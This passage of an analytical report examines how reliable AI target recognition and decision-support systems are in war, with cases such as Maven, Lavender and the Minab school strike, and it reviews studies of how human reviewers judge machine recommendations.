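| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did better without the background than with it, because the background clue that helped during training had become misleading. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more than the first, which had learned from ordinary photographs. Picking one of 40 vehicle types is harder than separating launchers from everything else, so the 22.8% can't be used to predict how well a launcher detector would do. Still, the size of the drop is a reason not to trust a score from scenes similar to those used in training.

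The viewing angle matters almost as much. Radar echoes and shadows change with the sensor's downward angle. Networks in Shaya's experiments got 83–89% right at an angle they had trained on. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

Shaya then gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and left out the other ten, as might happen if an army had photographed most but not all vehicles from above. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the ten missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when every type was missing at that angle. The network misidentified almost 90% of the missing vehicles as one of the 30 types it had been given at that angle. An analyst would have received a definite but wrong identification, with no sign that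 the library lacked images of the vehicle from that angle. As a precaution, Shaya suggests that the software calculate the difference between the current angle and the nearest one in the library, and pass the image to a person when the difference is large.

Changes in weather, lighting and location also make recognition less reliable. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in resolution, road networks and the layout of towns among the causes of poorer vehicle detection from the air. The researchers generated artificial aerial images of the new area for training, which improved their detection measure by 4–23% over training only on the original area.

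Real pictures of enemy weapons are hard to collect. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) also uses an image generator, with prompts that call for mud, snow, dust storms, thermal imaging and motion blur. A training set would have to cover a similarly wide range of conditions.

### Camouflage and decoys

Enemies may deliberately try to defeat recognition software, for example by camouflaging their vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of camouflage on a detector trained to distinguish 15 types of military vehicle. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects how well a detector identifies and locates objects. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the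 score most, followed by netting, because both break up a vehicle's outline. A covering that changes the surface but leaves the shape visible had less effect.

Adding computer-generated camouflage to a quarter of the training pictures raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. Even drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, so part of the benefit came simply from training on partly hidden vehicles. The test pictures all came from public sources, and most were ground-level close-ups in which a person could see the vehicle plainly. The detector mainly had difficulty telling tracked vehicles with turrets apart. Camouflage can also prevent detection at long range, which this test did not measure.

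Some patterns are designed to fool software rather than the human eye. Reifschneider tested images of patches with such patterns on boat hulls. The patches stopped the camera software from detecting the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but they never made it label a hostile boat as harmless, and they were a less serious threat than a physical disguise.

Decoys cause false matches rather than missed targets. Suppose the enemy in the 10,000-vehicle example adds 100 dummy launchers that match as well as real ones. At the strict threshold the detector reports 80 of them, and the share of reports that are real launchers drops from 62% to 38%, even though the detector tells launchers from lorries as well as before. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because it would remove real launchers and dummies at the same rate. The system needs a measurement that differs between the two, such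 as engine heat, though the enemy could imitate that by putting a heater in the dummy.

### What tests and wars have shown

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental targeting program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor looking at several missiles from almost straight above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time.

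The 90% figure in this story was the program's own confidence, not a result that testers had measured earlier or a level they expected. Simpson blamed the wrong training data and called the program "confidently wrong". Shaya later found the same combination of confidence and error when the library had gaps. The experiment changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Simpson did not report how many images it used.

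The best-known comparison with people involves Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cited Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. Air Force Times repeated the numbers in 2026 as Maven's accuracy for objects in general, with less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. York's figures are only for tanks and may not hold for other objects.

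Neither account includes the number of false matches. Software that called every vehicle a tank would identify every tank correctly, so the 60% and the 84% are comparable only if the people and the software made false matches at similar rates. The figures also date from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of how well Maven's current models perform.

Reports from Maven's first years show how much a detector's reported accuracy depends on the measure used. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cited an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The two claims may conflict, but both could be true. In the example above, the detector with the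 loose threshold classifies 95% of all vehicles correctly while 84% of its reports are wrong.

Kraus also describes a raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. A detector with many false matches can still be useful if a person has time to check its reports.

Tests from 2026 are better documented. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 new images of people and vehicles from military sites in France and Norway. None of the detectors had been trained on military images. The best reached an average precision of just under 30 out of 100. None scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air, though that test used a stricter rule for how closely the detector's box must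 fit the object.

These scores are not percentages of correct answers, and the detectors lost some points for drawing boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a soldier. Extra training on civilian drone pictures raised one detector's score from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial views but lowered it on ground views. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that armed forces still need to train detectors on military images. Their test therefore shows how free software performs without that training, which is not the best performance an army could get.

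There is less evidence from the front. According to the Air Force Times article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He expected it to do better in large offensives against targets in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate and not a test, although a company that sells such drones has little reason to understate how well they work. The estimate also fits the effect of camouflage that Stein and colleagues measured.

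### Why a correct label is not enough

Liezenga and colleagues recorded vehicles in France and Norway, including T-72 tanks. Labelling the tanks correctly would not have made them lawful targets, because they were on a test site in peacetime. A T-72 on a battlefield might belong to either side, or its crew might have abandoned it. The detectors in the study had only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", and the researchers point out that an operator would have to judge the threat.

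Labels are an even less reliable guide to legal status when the target is a person. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and it protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. "Person with rifle" could describe an enemy soldier, a police officer or a farmer guarding sheep. A soldier lying still may be wounded or taking aim. A soldier who is a lawful target can become protected within a minute, with no change in uniform, equipment or face.

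Developers could add classes for raised hands, white flags or the red cross on an ambulance, and a system that recognised them could prevent some unlawful attacks. But it would still be matching appearances, so someone too badly hurt to raise a hand would not match the class for surrender, and snow or a poor viewing angle could hide a flag as easily as a tank. Information about behaviour helps, but it has the same limit. Reifschneider's check can show that a pleasure boat is heading fast towards a naval base, but not whether the person steering it is attacking or lost.

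The problem also arises with buildings. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. The school had once been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated them. Air Force Times cites a CNN report that the U.S. military drew up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

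The U.S. military has not explained what part, if any, AI played in choosing the site. Better object recognition might not have helped, since software can recognise a building without establishing who uses it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Some targeting experts hope that automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps would catch such cases. Such checks depend on an up-to-date map and on someone stopping the strike when the map and the target list disagree.

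## Sending target recommendations to people

A target recommendation includes more than the label, such as "launcher", that recognition software gives a vehicle. Before a commander can act on the label, someone has to add where the vehicle is, how old the picture is, what other evidence there is, how urgent the target is and which weapon could reach it. Staff officers used to assemble this information from maps, phone calls and slides. Decision-support systems now do much of that work and show the result to the commander's staff as an entry in a list.

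### From scattered reports to an entry on a screen

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how such a system collects many kinds of data, from sensor reports and weather to social media, in one constantly updated store. The system uses this data to give each user information for their job. An officer in charge of a corps' artillery, for example, gets likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to attack them. The system also automates some of the steps that follow a decision, such as writing the order in the correct format and sending it.

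For the rocket launcher in the wooded valley, the process might look like this:

| Stage | What the software does | What people settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Merging reports | Combines a drone picture, a radio intercept and an informant's report that seem to concern the same vehicle | Which sources the system receives, and how close two reports must be to count as one |
| Detecting candidates | Flags the vehicle because its score passes the confidence threshold | The target types, the search area and the threshold |
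| Ranking | Places the vehicle above or below other candidates | What makes a target important or urgent |
| Attaching evidence | Adds coordinates, pictures and the time of the last sighting | What appears on the first screen and what takes extra clicks |
| Proposing a weapon | Lists aircraft, missiles or guns within range | How to weigh cost, delay and danger to civilians |
| Recording approval | Logs who accepted the entry and sends the order | Who may approve, and what they have to check |

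Mistakes in merging sensor reports can make weak evidence look strong. In the previous section's example, one report at the loose threshold meant a 16% chance that the vehicle was a launcher, and reports from two independent sensors raised that to 78%. If the software receives one report through two channels and counts it as two, the screen will show 78% instead of the correct 16%.

A system also can't merge reports it never receives. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at two possible new uses, ammunition supply and air mission planning. They found that much of the necessary data sat in slides and spreadsheets that individual units kept for themselves, and that writing the software was not the main obstacle.

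### How ranking and omission shape the choice

Suppose, for illustration, that a system ranks targets by multiplying three numbers: military value, confidence in the identification, and the chance that the information is still true. Real systems may use a quite different formula.

| Candidate | Value | Confidence | Chance it is still true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher seen six hours ago | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
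| Launcher seen five minutes ago | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Headquarters building, last checked eight years ago | 8 | 0.95 | 1 | 7.6 |

The building ranks first by a wide margin because someone assumed that buildings stay where they are, but the people inside can leave and others can move in. If the chance that it is still a headquarters is 0.3, its score falls to 2.28 and the recently sighted launcher ranks above it. The formula does not include civilians, so a family living beside any of these targets would not change the order.

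The order of the reports matters most when there isn't time to check them all. At the strict threshold, the detector in the previous section produced about 130 reports. At five minutes each, checking them all takes almost 11 hours. A team with four hours can check 48, and the ranking determines which 48. The other 82 or so go unchecked, which has much the same effect as if someone had rejected them.

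Omissions are harder to catch than false matches. A reviewer can remove a timber lorry that the system mistook for a launcher, but nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look for real launchers that scored too low to appear. The system can also leave out facts about a listed target, such as an analyst's doubt or a school next door, which makes the entry look more certain than it should.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

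The Israeli military's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) lists buildings and other facilities that militants may be using, while its Lavender system lists people. Most of what the public knows about both comes from the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. The Conversation's summary of that reporting quotes a description of Gospel as generating targets "almost automatically" and a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks people on Lavender's list and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

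An analyst can see an antenna or a guarded gate in a photograph of a building, but membership of an armed group usually leaves no mark that a camera could record. Software that recommends people as targets therefore has to infer membership from indirect evidence. Once another system links each person to a home, the list can also be used to select houses as targets.

Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, reported that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war in Gaza. This figure does not show how many people the army attacked. The system's formal purpose was to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones.

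According to the same report, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the reasons for a listing or the raw intelligence behind it. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, one source said officers spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, enough to make sure that the target was male. At that pace, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

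Checking that a target is male catches only the errors that put a woman or girl on the list, not those that put a man with no connection to Hamas on it. Where officers worked the way this source described, the list's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the software and its data. In a list of 37,000 people, each percentage point of error means 370 people wrongly marked.

The Israeli military disputed the reporting. Much of the disagreement is about whether, in practice, a listing was one piece of information for an analyst to weigh or something close to a decision. Abraham's account relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine identified only by initials, and it describes officers treating the system's output as though a person had made the decision. Six witnesses are enough to take seriously the claim that some units worked this way, but not to establish how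 common the practice was across the army or how long it lasted.

As the officers described it, Lavender was a decision-support system, and a person authorised each bombing. By the definitions in the first section, a human was in the loop throughout. Fortune (2024) observed that most coverage of AI in war had focused instead on "Terminator-style" autonomous weapons.

### The Maven Smart System

Baker (2026) recalls in *Kill Chain* that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against their company's part in Project Maven, which was then only software for finding objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System that American forces use today is a platform for planning strikes, and object detection is one of many sources feeding it. The detection scores in the previous section therefore give little idea of how good its recommendations are.

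Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace Maven's spread from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose first experiment with it, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps' targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field) had licences for it.

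The comparison with 2003 shows a large saving in labour, but not whether a staff one-hundredth the size chose targets better, worse or equally well. The two staffs also worked nearly 20 years apart, so some of the saving may come from better communications and databases unrelated to AI.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how people use Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank the ways of hitting them, taking account of fuel and munitions. Staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging items in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

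Maven's largest known test came in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons. Reports disagree about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents.

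These accounts may partly describe the same work in different words, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it. Baker thinks the attention to Claude was misplaced, because the targeting ran on Maven. That is a fair complaint about the coverage, but a summary that leaves out an important document can mislead an officer on any platform.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of U.S. Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot", and that AI tools could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but neither shows how long a person spends on each target. In a day, 20 people working around the clock could spend about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while 2,000 people could spend a combined 48 hours on each. The number of reviewers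 in Epic Fury is not public, and staff had prepared many of the targets long before the war.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, described in the previous section, came on the first day of that campaign. It has become the main test case for arguments about AI and targeting, though there is little evidence about what part AI played.

The Pentagon gave its inquiry into the Iran school strike to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April. Cohen found in July that Central Command had held on to it since then (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN). Members of Congress demanded its release that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It was still unpublished in late October.

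The most authoritative published findings are therefore those of the fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the school building was "the intended point of impact". This rules out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though their finding is not binding on any court.

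The death toll remains uncertain. The mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), fewer than Iranian state media had announced. The number of munitions that hit the school is also unclear, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction published by 95.5 WSB.

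#### How the building stayed on the list

Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Their accounts agree that American records still showed the school as part of the neighbouring base years after the wall had gone up. Just Security describes the Revolutionary Guard navy's buildings on the same block as a lawful target.

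People had several chances to correct the record. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to an analyst who questioned the assessment as early as 2019, after which the military kept revalidating the school as a target. A separate surveillance tool detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the target database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. The school also had a website and was active on social media, Air Force Times notes, so public sources could have helped too.

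The platform on which staff developed the targets contained warnings that intelligence was out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so out of "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike.

The workload probably made careful checking harder. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* cites a Washington Post report that staff had added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. It was unclear whether the school was among them.

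#### What is known about the role of AI

Early reports suggested that AI had not caused the error. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the lists over many years. The sources said that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff had selected well in advance.

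However, according to a later Bloomberg report cited by EconoTimes, Maven recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was his opinion rather than the finding of an inquiry.

The two sets of reports are compatible. If the database listed the building as a military site, Maven could have processed the entry correctly and still recommended the building as a target. People would then have made the original mistake, and the software would have passed it on, perhaps with a high ranking that made it look well founded. This is only one possible explanation, though no public evidence shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building. Determining how much the software contributed would require Maven's records of where it ranked the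 site, whether the entry showed the age of the intelligence, and how long the reviewers had the entry open.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare satellite pictures and search the internet far faster than people can. Human reviewers checked targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could send anything odd for automatic comparison with older images. It is unclear whether anyone requested that here. One tool had already detected the change at Minab, but this made no difference because nobody transferred the finding.

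Central Command has since changed its procedures. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so an old entry stays there until a person changes it. The new warnings could also fail, as the old ones did, if commanders are free to bypass them when in a hurry.

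The military may have made it harder to learn from the strike. A normal damage assessment ends with a full review of the relevant intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen reported that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and one American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. Central Command also restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

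### Britain's ASGARD and the "Decide" step

ASGARD is a British Army programme that connects sensors, software and weapons so that units can find and strike targets faster. Soldiers tried an early version on exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The Ministry of Defence issued a tender the same year for software to support the "Decide" step, which comes between finding a target and striking it.

Decision-support software can keep a human in the loop in very different ways. One program might show an officer several weapons, with the flight time and expected civilian harm for each, and leave the officer to compare them. Another might show a single recommended weapon above a button marked "approve", so that the officer needs a reason to refuse. The buyer can settle much of this design in the contract by requiring the software to show alternatives and the age of the evidence, and to record objections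 as well as approvals.

In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, it would be hard to judge whether ASGARD works. The ministry could measure the time from detection to strike, but it couldn't tell whether the faster choices were also better.

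### Whether faster recommendations make better strikes

Supporters have a good case that these systems can process more information than a staff can read. At Minab, the relevant facts were in an analyst's note, satellite pictures and the school's website, but no one brought them together in time. Faster warning is another plausible benefit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of an air defender who sees an approaching object on the screen together with the units able to intercept it. Someone facing an incoming missile cannot take an extra hour to decide, so software that saves a minute gives them more time to think.

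The evidence that software makes strikes more precise is weaker. The best-known figures, such as 20 people doing the work of 2,000, measure effort and output. Even if precision improves, civilians could be worse off if an army uses the time it saves to strike more targets. Suppose a staff nominates 50 targets a day and 4% are wrong, which is two mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate to 2% but lets the staff nominate 500 targets a day, there are ten mistakes a day. The total over the whole war would still halve if the number of targets were fixed, but it could rise if the army struck more of them.

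Albergotti raises the same worry, that automation could "make deadly errors at scale", while comparing AI in war with self-driving cars, which have accidents but fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison is limited because commanders want recommendation systems largely to produce more targets, whereas a safer car doesn't usually lead people to make ten times as many journeys. Lavender's reported inclusion of junior militants suggests how the number of targets can grow. When finding each name takes little work, an army can list people who would not previously have been worth an officer's time.

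Opaque ranking makes a large volume of recommendations even harder to review. An officer who can see why one target ranks above another can notice, for example, that a building ranks highly because of an eight-year-old report. But under the rules +972 Magazine describes, officers did not have to look at the reasons for a listing, so even a perfectly transparent system would have made little difference. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machine output and "short-circuiting critical human review".

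The value of speed also depends on the target. A mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, so a slow check can mean losing it, whereas the school in Minab had stood in the same place for years. Commanders planning the first day of a war have a reason to hit many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can react, but staff can check those sites in the months beforehand.

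## How operators judge a machine's recommendation

An officer who approves a recommended target has made a decision only if something about the target could have led them to refuse it. If they would have approved whatever the software recommended, the choice was made by the people who set up the software.

Even careful review has limits. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, the detector produced 590 reports at its loose threshold, and 95 of them were right. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of the wrong reports and 5% of the right ones.

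| Procedure | Launchers approved | False matches approved | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, no review | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Loose threshold, one review | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Loose threshold, two independent reviews | 86 | 79 | 52% |
| Strict threshold, no review | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Strict threshold, one review | 76 | 20 | 79% |

One review removes almost 300 false matches, but more than two thirds of the 288 vehicles that remain are not launchers. Reviewers would have to reject 82% of the wrong reports to reduce that share to half. Raising the threshold helps more than adding a reviewer, but it also excludes ten launchers. The row with two reviews also depends on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both look at the same picture and the second can see that the first has approved it.

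### What a real review needs

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes only under certain conditions:

- There has to be enough time. Ten seconds for each of the 590 reports adds up to about 100 minutes, and five minutes each to 49 hours. One Israeli officer spoke of about 20 seconds per target for Lavender, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong.
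- The reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask whether people should answer for harm when a system supplied everything they knew about the event.
- The reviewer has to be able to do the task. Someone who can't tell a launcher from a timber lorry in a thermal image has no basis for overruling software that claims to.
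- The reviewer needs the authority to refuse, without a penalty for using it. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which operators have a duty but not the power to carry it out. An officer whose commander counts targets per day may have the power on paper and still be reluctant to use it.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the machine gave no alert. The largest experiment on a military task tested for the first error. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

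Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. With advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those who knew most. People who had got every practice round wrong switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

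Horowitz and Kahn take the rise and fall as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but switching does not always show bias. The advice was designed to be right in only half of the cases, and a person who switched to a right answer used it well. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had little basis for judging the advice.

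Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed errors only in the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

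The cadets' training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The estimates already allow for the cadets' greater knowledge of AI and greater skill at the task, where they got 77% of practice answers right against the civilians' 52%. Neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets must account for much of the gap, perhaps their military education or the kind of person who applies to West Point. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

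A cadet in a survey also has less reason to trust the machine than an officer who has used one for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time and may well have stopped doing it.

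### When people reject good advice

In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement. Operators may also switch off a system they distrust before it can help. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot who did this in an earlier American test, convinced that the AI assistant would endanger the aircraft.

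It is hard to tell how often people reject correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4% of the trials they counted and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. But the study treated keeping one's first answer as rejecting the advice, and it may have included trials in which the AI agreed with that answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who kept a correct first answer were counted as rejecting good advice. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine. The finding that cadets and civilians had similar rates is more reliable than the rates.

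The two errors also trade off, as they do when someone sets the detector's threshold. A reviewer told to be more sceptical will reject more timber lorries mistaken for launchers, but also more real launchers.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams from several companies and one military team spent about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

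| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Responding to problems such as a target to strike or aircraft to refuel | Seven times faster with AI | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| July 2025 | Choosing a weapon for a known target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Error rates similar to people's; about 70% of one company's suggestions valid |
| September 2025 | Planning a whole course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

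Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the results of the first trial. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that in the second trial the staff produced three plans and the software produced ten, not all of which would have worked. He gave the example of pairing an infrared-guided weapon with a target under cloud.

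DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody can review that many in an hour, since it leaves less than 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their solutions, so a battle manager would look at the top few and rely on the software to have put the right ones there.

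The Air Force evaluated the plans itself to produce September's 97% and 48% figures, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, names no outside judge. Neither account explains what made a plan "tactically valid" or whether the assessors knew which plans came from software.

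The comparison also set the best of several tools against people working outside their normal jobs. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took participants out of their comfort zone and put them under stress. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which the people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the 97% had cleaned up the data and rewritten the spreadsheets and text so that its program could process them. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in July, and people added its effects by hand.

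Even with all those allowances, the machine's lead is large, and it makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose a reviewer correctly identifies 80% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. If 97 out of 100 plans are valid, the reviewer rejects about 19 good plans to catch two or three bad ones. That is a poor trade-off for rerouting a tanker aircraft, but it may be a very good one for a strike on a building, because a wrongly rejected plan can often be reviewed again, while a wrongly approved strike can't be undone.

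Reports since then have covered speed more than quality. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies, and one captain's team handled five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reported that the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, the official account of a two-week trial with a similar set-up, gives no validity figures.

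### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three airmen. They also destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, so two of the 11 objects they shot down were friendly. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

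The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery's crew. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide.

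Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry had found no single cause. The battery was following its rules for self-defence. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered an electronic challenge with a friendly code, had failed. The Patriot's programmed criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too wide, and the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) lists firing doctrine and training as further factors, and reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of its communications equipment. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working on its own, not that the computer fired without the crew.

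A human was in the loop, but hardly any of the conditions for a real review were met. The crew had a minute to decide. Their communications were impaired and they received no friendly code from the aircraft, so they had little information to check the computer's classification against, and their training had not prepared them well to doubt it. They could have held fire, but their rules favoured shooting. It would be unfair to blame the decision entirely on blind trust in a machine, because an attentive crew with the same screen and orders might have fired too.

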